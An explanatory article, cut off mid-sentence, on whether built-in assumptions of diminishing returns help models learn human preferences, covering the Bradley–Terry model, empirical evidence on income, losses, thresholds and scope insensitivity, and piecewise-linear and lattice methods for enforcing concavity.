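# Do built-in assumptions such as diminishing returns help machines learn human preferences?

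## Learning preferences, and what diminishing returns means

Suppose a model predicts how much a renter will like a flat, partly from its floor area. If two flats are otherwise the same, most people would expect the renter to care a good deal about having 60 square metres instead of 50, and less about having 100 instead of 90. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce a way of building that expectation into the model, so that the predicted liking must level off with size even where noise in the training data produces a different pattern. The alternative is to leave the expectation out, gather more data, and rely on the model to learn the levelling-off.

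Both are forms of preference learning, which means estimating a utility function from choices, comparisons, ratings or behaviour. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Recommendation systems rely on such estimates. Much of chatbot training does too: people judge which of two answers is better, and developers fit a model to their judgments.

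A shape constraint requires the learned function to be monotone, concave or convex in chosen inputs, whatever the data look like. A monotone function never reverses direction. For example, more floor area never lowers the predicted liking, or a longer commute never raises it. As the input grows, the slope of a concave function never rises and the slope of a convex function never falls. Shape constraints are one source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

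A shape constraint can prevent a model from learning a misleading pattern from a few unusual examples. If the three largest flats in the data happened to go to unusually enthusiastic renters, a flexible model without the constraint may learn a curve that rises sharply at the end. Gupta and colleagues add that a shape constraint has no strength setting to tune, since the designer either imposes it or does not, and that the people who maintain the model know at least one thing about how it will behave after retraining on new data.

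### From utilities to choices

No utility function predicts every choice. A renter who on the whole prefers 60 square metres will sometimes take the flat with 50, perhaps because the sun was out on the day of the visit. A random utility model allows for this: people choose the option with the highest utility plus random error, so they sometimes choose a worse one. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option A over option B has a short formula:

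$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Economists have long used the same formula under the name "binary logit model" (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

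As a made-up example, the renter's utility could be 2.0 for a flat of 50 square metres, 3.0 for 60, 4.6 for 90 and 4.9 for 100. The utilities of the two small flats differ by 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the renter chooses the larger one. The utilities of the two large flats differ by only 0.3, so the probability falls to about 0.57. Ten extra square metres add less utility when the flat is already large, so the renter's choice between the two large flats is closer to even.

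Preference learning reverses this calculation. It starts with recorded choices and looks for the utility function that makes them most probable. With the utilities above, the renter chooses the 60-square-metre flat over the 50-square-metre one with probability 0.73, and the smaller flat with probability 0.27. Many records of the renter choosing the smaller flat would bring the two utilities closer together and eventually reverse their order. For language models, the options are answers to a prompt, and a neural network computes the utility of each answer. Training this network on human judgements produces a reward model, and developers then train another system to get higher scores from it.

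The formula uses only differences in utility. Adding 10 to the utility of every flat changes no probability, so choices cannot determine the absolute level of utility. This is one of several limits on what can be learned from choices, but it does not affect the question of curvature, because adding a constant does not change any slope.

### Which shapes count as diminishing returns

Returns are diminishing when each additional unit of an input changes the output less than the one before, and accelerating when it changes the output more. A concave curve has diminishing returns where it rises and accelerating returns where it falls.

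| | Concave (slope never rises) | Convex (slope never falls) |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Diminishing returns: liking for a flat as floor area grows | Accelerating returns: a firm's output as its workers specialise |
| Decreasing | Accelerating returns: liking for a flat as street noise grows, if each extra decibel grates more than the last | Diminishing returns: time spent in a shop as the number of cashiers grows |

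Diminishing returns are easy to misidentify when a function decreases. Suppose the average wait in a shop is 12 minutes with one cashier, 6 with two, 4 with three and 3 with four. The successive changes are −6, −2 and −1, so each added cashier shortens the wait by less than the one before. Returns diminish, but the curve is convex because its slope rises towards zero. "Concave" and "diminishing returns" are interchangeable only when the function increases. Some concave functions are neither increasing nor decreasing throughout. For example, liking for room temperature follows a concave curve that rises to a peak and then falls.

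A straight line passes both tests, since its slope neither rises nor falls. A diminishing-returns constraint therefore prevents the learned curve from getting steeper but still allows it to be straight. The designer also has to choose the scale of the input. A curve that levels off in square metres may be a straight line in the logarithm of square metres, so the same constraint allows different curves depending on the scale.

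### One input at a time, or several together

With two or more inputs, "concave" can mean two things. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with a party whose success depends on the number of guests and the number of bottles of wine. It is reasonable to expect diminishing returns in guests for any fixed amount of wine, and in wine for any fixed number of guests. This is concavity in each input with the others held fixed. Joint concavity is a stronger condition because it requires the function to be concave along every straight line through the space of inputs, including the line where guests and bottles increase together, one bottle per guest.

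Returns can diminish in each input separately but accelerate when the inputs rise together. Suppose a party's success equals (guests × bottles of wine)^0.75. With wine held at 4 bottles, raising the guests from 4 to 8 adds about 5.5 to success, and raising them from 8 to 12 adds about 4.8. Raising guests and bottles together from 4 of each to 8 adds about 14.6, and raising both from 8 to 12 adds about 18.9. This pattern is ordinary because guests and wine are complements, each worth more when there is more of the other, and strong complementarity breaks joint concavity.

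In calculus terms, curvature in one input restricts only the second derivative with respect to that input. Joint concavity also restricts the mixed derivatives, which describe how the inputs interact. For two inputs $x$ and $y$ it requires

$$f_{xx} \le 0, \qquad f_{yy} \le 0, \qquad f_{xx}f_{yy} \ge f_{xy}^2$$

and the party formula fails the last of these. Gupta and colleagues report that they found it easier to judge when the one-input assumption is warranted, and harder to reason about the joint one for real problems. Their lattice models, which are adjustable look-up tables, can impose curvature one input at a time, while the neural networks they built for comparison impose it jointly. Two systems that both carry the label "diminishing returns" can thus assume different things about people, and a failure of the joint version is no evidence against the one-input version.

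### Why "data alone" is a matter of degree

The usual stand-in for learning from data alone is an unconstrained model, meaning a flexible model, such as an ordinary neural network, with no shape constraint. It must still have an inductive bias, because data never determine what to predict for cases outside them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and a learner has to predict which are tasty. Suppose it has been told whether six of them are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers for the other two, and all four fit the data perfectly. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four combinations makes both predictions right, two make one of them right, and one makes both wrong. The learner therefore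 has a reason to choose one prediction over another only if it has some prior leaning towards one combination.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, which some readers have drawn from such theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They argue that it depends on treating every combination as equally likely, which amounts to assuming a world where nobody can learn anything. They accept a weaker but still important claim, that for any learner that works from data only, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. They also distinguish such learners from ones that take both data and a model the user explicitly chooses. A shape constraint is an explicit choice of this kind. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws a similar distinction within statistics between Bayesians, who state their bias at the start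 as a prior probability for each hypothesis, and frequentists, who introduce theirs through the hypotheses they decide to test.

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, illustrates an unstated assumption with the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines forever. The result is decent near the data, but further out it predicts energy that falls without limit. Many neural networks behave similarly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They proved that, for two-layer networks under idealised training, predictions outside the training data quickly approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. According to *Exactness at Inference*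 (2026), the proof does not automatically carry over to the smoother units now in common use.

If a ReLU network is trained on floor area alone, using flats of up to 100 square metres, its prediction for a flat of 200 will rest on roughly constant returns from somewhere near 100 onwards. Nobody wrote that assumption down, and few people would defend it. Stated constraints do not entirely remove the problem either. The lattice models of Gupta and colleagues treat any input above the top of their range as if it were at the top, so returns beyond that point are zero.

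The Bradley–Terry formula, which both sides of the comparison usually use, adds another assumption, that a single ordering lies behind the choices. If a renter tends to prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of utilities can reproduce the pattern. Fang and colleagues point out that a full table of choice probabilities for $n$ options has $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers, while the Bradley–Terry model has $n-1$. For ten flats, that is 45 against 9. When the true preferences break an assumption built into the model, the model is misspecified. Training a misspecified Bradley–Terry model still produces an answer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, given enough data, the fit settles on the closest available Bradley–Terry model, with each pair of options weighted in proportion to how often the data compare them.

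Unstated biases can still be useful. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world data are mostly simple, meaning that a short description can reproduce them, and that neural networks also favour simple functions. If they are right, a general-purpose bias may already provide much of the benefit that a designer hopes to get from a special-purpose one. Whether a stated assumption adds anything to those that come with the architecture is then an empirical question.

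### Four meanings of "help"

A claim that a diminishing-returns assumption "helps" can mean any of four things.

1. Better prediction for similar cases. The model has a lower test error, which is its prediction error on examples that played no part in training, and those examples come from the same source as the training data.
2. Better prediction for new cases. Here there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases that trained the model and the cases it meets in use. A model of attitudes to risk might come from choices between insurance plans and then have to predict choices of another kind. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, call the average error on a sample from a new domain the transfer error.
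3. Closer recovery of the true preferences. The learned utility function lies near the person's actual one. Researchers can check this directly only when they know the truth, as they do for simulated people.
4. Better results when something optimises the learned preferences. The yardstick is how good the resulting outcome is by the person's true utility function.

A model that predicts well for cases similar to its training data may predict poorly for different ones. For example, two models trained on flats of 40 to 100 square metres may agree closely within that range but disagree widely about a flat of 200. A test set from the same source as the training data contains no flat that large, so the two models get nearly the same test error.

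Prediction and recovery come apart for a subtler reason, which Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out with a standard formula. For a model that predicts a numerical rating, the expected squared error on a new case is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the variation that no model can predict. Bias is the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much the prediction varies between those sets. A constraint typically lowers variance, because the model can fit less of the noise, but it adds bias if it is false. Suppose a model with a false constraint has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.05, while an unconstrained model has no bias and a variance of 0.12. The constrained model predicts better, with an error of 0.09 against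 0.12, excluding noise. With ten times the data, the variances might shrink to 0.005 and 0.012, and the constrained model would then predict worse, with an error of 0.045 against 0.012. Shmueli shows that a wrong but simpler model tends to predict better when data are noisy or samples are small, and cautions against inferring that the better predictor is the truer model.

Bias squared plus variance is also the average squared distance between the learned curve and the true one. With little data, the false constraint may therefore bring the learned curve closer to the true one on average but give it the wrong shape. That would be a failure of recovery for anyone who wants to know whether a person's returns diminish. Predicting choices and recovering preferences differ even more when people make systematic mistakes. If renters reliably overrate flats with fresh paint, a model that copies the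 error predicts their choices well but misdescribes which flats they would be glad to live in.

Optimisation changes the standard again, because it depends on comparisons that ordinary tests may rarely include. For example, an architect might divide 150 square metres between two renters who have the made-up utilities above and count equally. A split of 50 and 100 gives a total utility of 2.0 + 4.9 = 6.9. An even split gives at least 7.6, since a concave curve through those utilities puts a flat of 75 square metres at 3.8 or more. A model with a straight-line utility function might rank individual flats perfectly, because it still prefers larger flats, yet it would rate the two splits as equal. Conversely, a badly wrong utility function does no harm if the best available option is the same under the true one.

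*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model far more slowly than a much less accurate one. Accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, reflects only whether the model puts two answers in the right order, not how far apart it scores them. If it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, the gradient that drives training is almost zero. A utility function that flattens towards the top narrows the gaps between good answers, so it could slow training even if it describes people's preferences correctly.

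## Measurements of whether human preferences show diminishing returns

A false shape constraint keeps a learned utility function from matching the true one, however much data the system has, so it matters whether people's preferences have the shape that designers assume. Some researchers treat this as settled. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), for example, write in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* that economic theory "dictates" increasing, concave utility functions. Measurements support this shape fairly well for income. The evidence for other goods is patchier, and some of it shows a different shape.

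### Bernoulli's curve and aversion to risk

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738) that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains produces logarithmic utility, $u(w) = \log w$. An extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with 10,000 dollars as to someone with 100,000, and every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Bernoulli took no measurements to test this, and Mises Daily, a libertarian economics publication, complains that he had "only pure assertion to offer".

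Concave utility makes people averse to risk. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility and 10,000 dollars can stake 5,000 on a fair coin. She ends with 15,000 or 5,000, which averages out at the 10,000 she has now. Her average utility, however, is

$$\tfrac12\log 15{,}000+\tfrac12\log 5{,}000=\log\sqrt{15{,}000\times 5{,}000}\approx\log 8{,}660$$

The gamble is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed 8,660 dollars, so she would pay up to 1,340 dollars to avoid it. Losing 5,000 dollars would lower her utility more than winning 5,000 would raise it.

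According to expected-utility theory, people choose the option with the highest average utility. In that theory, only concave utility can make people risk-averse, so the gambles people refuse seem to directly measure how curved their utility is.

### Why small gambles are a poor measure

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. Bernoulli's curve predicts that only people who own less than 1,100 dollars would refuse. A more sharply curved function could explain why wealthier people refuse too, but Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) shows that the curvature would have to be absurdly sharp.

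Rabin's argument works for any increasing, concave function. Take a person who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11. The 11 dollars above her current wealth must be worth no more to her than the 10 dollars below it, so the average dollar above is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar below. Because the function is concave, the highest dollar above is worth no more than the average above, and the lowest dollar below is worth at least as much as the average below. Those two dollars are 21 dollars apart, so the value of a dollar falls to 10/11 or less with every 21 dollars of extra wealth. After ten such steps, or 210 dollars, it is at most 39% of its starting value. After 43 steps, or about 900 dollars, it is below 2%, so making a prize larger than that adds very little to its value for her. Rabin calculates that a person who always refuses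 to risk 100 dollars for 110 at even odds must also refuse to risk 1,000 dollars for any sum at those odds.

The argument does not require her to refuse at every level of wealth. Suppose she turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 105 whenever she has less than 350,000. Then at 340,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing 4,000 dollars or gaining 635,670, even if her utility is a straight line from 350,000 upwards.

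Rabin thinks that diminishing returns explain much of people's aversion to large risks, such as those they insure against. He prefers to explain aversion to small risks by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss from one's present position more heavily than an equal gain. Abandoning expected-utility theory does not by itself solve the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends Rabin's argument to rival theories. Cox and Sadiraj object that the problem affects utility defined over total wealth but not utility defined over income (summarised in Schechter, 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). Both Rabin's proposal and this objection make it crucial whether utility is defined over total wealth, income, or gains and losses. A learner that fits one concave function of total wealth to refusals of small gambles may predict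 choices about other small gambles well but large ones very badly.

### Income and happiness

Surveys avoid gambles altogether by asking people how they feel. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, combined six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that the utility of an extra unit of income follows

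$$u'(y)=y^{-\rho}$$

where $y$ is income and $\rho$ is a number to estimate. A value of 0 means a straight line, 1 means Bernoulli's logarithm, and anything below 0 means accelerating returns. The six estimates ran from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26, so a tenfold rise in income makes an extra dollar worth about 18 times less. This is close agreement for such different surveys. Estimates from risky choices, as Layard and colleagues note, range from 0 to 10 or more. A formula with a single number for curvature cannot reveal a plateau or a threshold, though.

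In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) analysed data from more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, using methods that combine many decision trees and assume no particular curve. Predicted life satisfaction followed the logarithm of income over much of the range, then stopped rising at about 50,000 euros in Germany and 40,000 pounds in Britain, after adjustment for household size. The American data showed no plateau, but their top income band began at 100,000 dollars. These flexible models found diminishing returns without a built-in assumption, but they used samples of at least 26,000 people per country and year, and few systems have that much data about a single input.

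Researchers have argued more about day-to-day mood. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that it stopped improving at an income of about 75,000 dollars. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used over a million real-time reports and found that average mood rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above 80,000 dollars as below. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed those data in *Income and emotional well-being*. The 33,391 employed American adults in the sample had rated how they felt on a 100-point scale, typically three times a day for several weeks.

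The three researchers compared people at the same rank of happiness within each income group. At the 15th percentile, where people are unhappy, a doubling of income was associated with about 1.3 more points of happiness up to 100,000 dollars and about 0.2 more above that. At the 30th percentile, the two figures were about 0.9 and 0.8. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster with income above 100,000 dollars than below it. All these effects are small. Median happiness was about five points higher at 250,000 dollars than at 15,000.

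The steepening among the happiest people is relative to the logarithm of income, so it does not support the conclusion Capra and Kniesner (2025) draw in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, that the utility of extra income is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. A straight line in log income means that an extra 100,000 dollars adds as much happiness for someone earning 100,000 as an extra 50,000 does for someone earning 50,000, so each dollar adds half as much. Even for the happiest group, the fitted line is straight in log income both below and above 100,000, so returns per dollar diminish within each range and could increase only around 100,000, where the slope changes. For returns per dollar to keep increasing, the slope against log income would have to more than double every time income doubled.

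The join is also doubtful, because the researchers took its position from the 2010 study. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) let the data determine the shape of the line and found only weak evidence that it bends at all, even for unhappy people. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) assumed a single break but searched for the position that fitted best, and found a plateau from about 200,000 dollars at every level of happiness tested. Only three of the fifteen income brackets lie above that point, so little data supports the plateau. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) provides evidence against a plateau by comparing 33,269 people of varied incomes with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people. The wealthy were happier than people earning more than 500,000 dollars a year, according to Bloomberg's *You Can Never Have Too Much Money, Happiness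 Researcher Finds*. The dispute matters little for a diminishing-returns constraint, since a logarithmic curve and a curve with a plateau both satisfy it.

A more serious difficulty is that surveys record what people report, and the scale itself can create a curve. Killingsworth and colleagues blame the 2010 plateau partly on yes-or-no questions such as whether someone had felt happy "a lot of the day". Most people on high incomes gave the most favourable answer, which left no room to register greater happiness. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, states the general problem. If $h(y)$ is actual happiness at income $y$, and people report $R(y)=r(h(y))$, then

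$$R''(y)=r''(h)\,h'(y)^2+r'(h)\,h''(y)$$

Reported happiness can be concave ($R''<0$) even when actual happiness is linear ($h''=0$), if people grow reluctant to mark the top of the scale ($r''<0$). Similarly, a system that learns from star ratings might attribute the curvature of people's rating habits to their preferences.

Nobody can measure happiness independently of reports, so Oswald used height to test whether people's reports curve away from the true values. He asked 219 students to mark how tall they felt on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them. A straight line explained 56% of the variation in their answers and a curve 57%. He detected no curvature among men or women separately. Layard and colleagues looked for a similar distortion in their happiness data, and correcting for it reduced their estimate of how quickly returns diminish only from 1.26 to 1.24.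 Diminishing returns to income are therefore probably not just a result of how people answer surveys. However, nearly all the income evidence compares richer people with poorer people, and the curve for one person who becomes richer could differ.

There is less direct evidence of diminishing returns for ordinary goods than textbooks suggest. Horowitz, List and McConnell (2007) remark in *A Test of Diminishing Marginal Value* that economists had built much of their theory on this assumption with "little direct verification".

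### Preferences with other shapes

The best-known exception concerns losses. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of the 95 who answered, 80% took the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. In expected-utility theory, a function that is concave everywhere cannot produce this switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses.

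Prospect theory explains this with a value function that starts from the person's present position, or another reference point, and treats gains and losses differently. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the gain or loss. The first 100 dollars gained add about 58 units of value and the next 100 about 48. The first 100 lost take away about 129, and the next 100 about 109. The curve is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses. Leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities, a person with this value function refuses an even-odds gamble unless the gain is more than about 2.5 times the loss. That ratio is the same for small and large stakes, so Rabin's absurd results do not arise.

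A designer who requires utility to be concave in money would model losses incorrectly. The designer can instead use the size of the loss as the input and assume diminishing returns in it, so that each additional dollar lost reduces value by less than the one before. Value is then a decreasing, convex function of the loss. This requires knowing the reference point from which a person measures gains and losses, which can change. For example, a worker who expected a bonus of 1,000 dollars and received 600 may regard the payment as a loss of 400. Models trained on choices between gambles have to account for changes in the reference point.

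Another exception comes from people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Friedman and Savage proposed in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948) that utility is concave at low incomes, convex in a middle range and concave again at high ones. The convex part might represent a move into a higher social class, which a small rise in income cannot bring. Their evidence was mostly that people both buy insurance and gamble. Other explanations, such as a taste for gambling or a tendency to overestimate small chances, fit this behavior equally well, so it is weak evidence of how common such curves are.

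Thresholds are easier to establish. Bernoulli described a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. The prisoner would value that gain more than a poorer man would, and the ducat that completes the ransom is worth far more to him than those before it. Train fares, deposits on flats and pass marks in exams work the same way. A traveller with 90% of the fare can't buy the ticket. A concave curve fitted to such a preference spreads the value of reaching the threshold over amounts below it.

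Some goods, such as room temperature, have a best amount. Fanger's research on thermal comfort, published in 1970, led to a standard formula for the share of people dissatisfied with the temperature. On a seven-point scale from cold to hot, about 5% are dissatisfied when the average person feels neutral, 26% when the average is one point away from neutral, 77% at two points and 99% at three. A constraint that more is always better would be wrong here. Concavity also fails away from the peak. A concave curve would fall faster with each step, but satisfaction falls by 21 percentage points, then 51, then only 22, which gives the curve a bell shape. However, the curve describes how many people are comfortable, and one person's discomfort might keep getting worse after nearly everyone is dissatisfied.

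Diminishing returns can also fail to hold for goods that people use together. A left shoe on its own is worth almost nothing, and the matching right shoe adds nearly the whole value of the pair. Returns therefore increase from the first shoe to the second, though they probably diminish if the input is the number of pairs.

### Lives, birds and insensitivity to scale

In the hardest case, people's answers show diminishing returns very clearly. In a study published in 1993, Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average payment by a tenth.

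People treat human lives in a similar way. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes an experiment in which participants stated the fewest lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve 10 million dollars for fighting a disease. The median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when 290,000 were at risk. Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing and compares it to the way one more candle is obvious in a dark room but invisible in a bright one. He also suggests that compassion can shrink as the number of victims grows, in which case the value people place on saving lives would not always increase with the number saved.

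Such answers arguably express what people value. Someone may care more about the survival of a species than about individual birds, and the bird survey also said that the deaths came to at most about 2% of the population, so to that person the three plans achieve nearly the same thing. Households also have limited budgets, and some people give to do their share, which may be the same sum whatever the size of the problem. A designer who overrides these answers is substituting someone else's values for those of the people surveyed.

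One reason to call these answers errors is that they depend on how someone divides the birds into questions. If the answers measure a single utility function of the number of birds, the first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each and the next 198,000 about 0.004 cents each. Yet a campaign for another 2,000 birds at a different pond would presumably raise about another 80 dollars. Each participant also saw only one number, with no scale for judging whether it was large.

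Returns to income diminish because the same person receives every dollar and meets her most urgent needs first. But each life saved belongs to a different person, who loses just as much by dying in a large disaster as in a small one. Slovic considers two standards defensible. Either every life has equal value, or lives become more valuable as deaths begin to threaten the survival of a whole people. Neither standard produces the flattening curve, and he treats the numbing as a failure of moral intuition. The case for calling the flattening an error seems much stronger for human lives, but it is less clear for birds, because someone who cares about a species can coherently care little about the exact number.

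A diminishing-returns constraint would not correct insensitivity to scale, because that error already produces the shape the constraint requires. *Bayesian optimization with shape constraints* (Jauch and Peña, 2016) suggests that shape constraints can correct systematic biases in the utilities people state, but this is possible only when a bias produces the wrong shape. In the bird study, a gently rising straight line from 2,000 to 200,000 birds passes within $1.50 of all three averages, and an increasing, concave function could rise steeply at first and then follow that line. An unconstrained model would learn much the same thing from the same answers. A designer who went further and fixed utility as a logarithmic function of the number of lives would impose numbing even on people who do not show it.

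Such a model could predict further survey answers well and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a system values each rescue plan at what people say they would pay for it, and adds up the values. Two plans that save 2,000 birds each score 160 together, while one plan that saves 200,000 scores 88. A system that maximises the score would save 4,000 birds and let 200,000 die. If people on reflection want as many birds as possible to live, the designer has to assume that value rises more nearly in proportion to the number of birds saved, despite people's survey answers.

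| Good | Measured shape | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income, up to about 200,000 dollars a year | Diminishing returns, close to logarithmic | Strong for reported well-being, with large samples in many countries; weaker for actual happiness |
| Income above that | Either a plateau or a continued slow rise | Weak: few people, and conflicting analyses |
| Gains and losses from a reference point | Concave for gains, convex and steeper for losses | Strong in experiments on choice |
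| Income that could change a person's social class | Concave, then convex, then concave | Weak: an inference from insurance and gambling |
| Ordinary consumer goods | Diminishing returns, by common assumption | Few direct tests |
| Money towards a ransom, fare or deposit | A jump at the threshold | Clear in individual cases; no measure of how common they are |
| Room temperature | A peak, with a bell-shaped curve around it | Strong for the share of people who are comfortable |
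| Goods used together, such as shoes | Accelerating returns until the set is complete | Clear in individual cases; depends on the unit |
| Birds or human lives saved | Almost flat beyond small numbers | Strong for stated values; disputed for birds, and weak for lives, as evidence of what people value on reflection |

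## How a model can be made to obey diminishing returns

A designer can build diminishing returns into a model tightly or loosely. The methods range from using a formula that fixes nearly the whole curve in advance to training an ordinary model and correcting its predictions afterwards. In preference learning, the assumption normally applies to the utility function. Narayan and Zhao's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* mostly discusses models that predict ratings, but it notes that any differentiable measure of error will work, so a designer can use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the same models to recorded choices.

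### A fixed formula

The simplest method is to write the curve down. With a logarithm, the utility of a flat of $x$ square metres is

$$u(x)=a\log x,\qquad a\ge 0$$

and the data determine only the number $a$. For several inputs, the designer can use an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Returns then diminish at every positive floor area, however far from the data, and a single number takes little data to estimate.

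However, a logarithm also fixes how quickly returns diminish. The renter with made-up utilities of 2.0, 3.0, 4.6 and 4.9 for flats of 50, 60, 90 and 100 square metres has diminishing returns throughout. The step from 50 to 60 adds 1.0, which requires $a$ to be about 5.5, but the step from 90 to 100 adds 0.3, which requires $a$ to be about 2.8. No logarithm can match both steps, however much data is available. A formula with a second adjustable number might fit this renter, but every formula leaves out some curves with diminishing returns.

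Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning*, describe shape constraints as a middle ground between restrictive formulas and fully flexible models.

### A curve made of straight pieces

Gupta and colleagues build their models from curves made of straight pieces. The designer fixes $K$ positions along the input, $\nu_1<\nu_2<\dots<\nu_K$, placing more of them where there are more training examples. Training then sets the height $\beta_k$ of the curve at each position, and straight lines join the heights. In practice 5 to 50 positions are usually enough. Two sets of inequalities give diminishing returns:

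$$\beta_k\ge\beta_{k-1}$$

$$\frac{\beta_{k-1}-\beta_{k-2}}{\nu_{k-1}-\nu_{k-2}}\;\ge\;\frac{\beta_k-\beta_{k-1}}{\nu_k-\nu_{k-1}}$$

The upper inequality keeps the curve from falling, and the lower one keeps each piece from being steeper than the one before it. For something people dislike, such as the distance to a coffee shop, reversing both inequalities gives a curve that falls and levels off.

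Suppose noisy data have pushed the heights of a floor-area curve to the values in the first row:

| Floor area (square metres) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height before correction | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Height after correction | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The slopes of the four pieces are 0.10, 0.06, −0.01 and 0.05 per square metre. The curve falls between 80 and 100 square metres, which breaks the upper inequality, and then steepens, which breaks the lower one. The correction finds the heights that satisfy both inequalities with the smallest sum of squared changes. It lowers the heights at 80 and 120 by 0.2 and raises the one at 100 by 0.4. The slopes become 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the constraint allows the last two to be equal. If the designer had required only that the curve never fall, the correction would have moved the third and fourth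 heights to 4.1 and left the fifth at 5.0, so the curve would go flat and then climb again.

Training adjusts the heights to reduce prediction error on a batch of examples, corrects them to satisfy the inequalities, and moves on to the next batch. The correction takes little computation because each inequality is linear and involves only two or three heights. According to Narayan and Zhao, requiring a curve to be monotone lets the designer use more positions with little risk of overfitting, because it rules out some of the wrong shapes the curve could take.

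The curves of Gupta and colleagues are constant outside the range of the positions, so the corrected curve above gives a flat of 200 square metres the same utility, 4.8, as one of 120. This is consistent with diminishing returns, since a concave curve that levels off at the top is still concave. But the slope rises from zero below 40 square metres to 0.10 just above, which breaks the assumption because returns increase there. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs above the minimum.

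The flat ending is a choice by the designers, and the constraint does not require it. At every floor area from 40 to 120, the corrected curve is equal to the lowest of three straight lines:

$$\min\{\,1+0.10(x-40),\;\;3+0.05(x-60),\;\;4+0.02(x-80)\,\}$$

Any concave curve made of straight pieces can be written in this form. Nothing makes the formula stop at 120, and it gives a flat of 200 square metres a utility of 6.4 instead of 4.8 while fitting the data equally well.

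### Look-up tables for several inputs

An additive model cannot express that extra space is worth more in a bright flat than in a dark one. A lattice model can, because it feeds the curves into a look-up table. Each curve first converts its input into a score between 0 and 1. The table stores a value for every combination of lowest and highest scores, and the model interpolates between them. With $z_1$ as the score for floor area and $z_2$ as the score for daylight, the utility is

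$$f=(1-z_1)(1-z_2)\,\theta_1+(1-z_1)z_2\,\theta_2+z_1(1-z_2)\,\theta_3+z_1z_2\,\theta_4$$

where $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the values for a small dark flat, a small bright one, a large dark one and a large bright one.

For a fixed amount of daylight, this formula is a straight line in the area score, with slope

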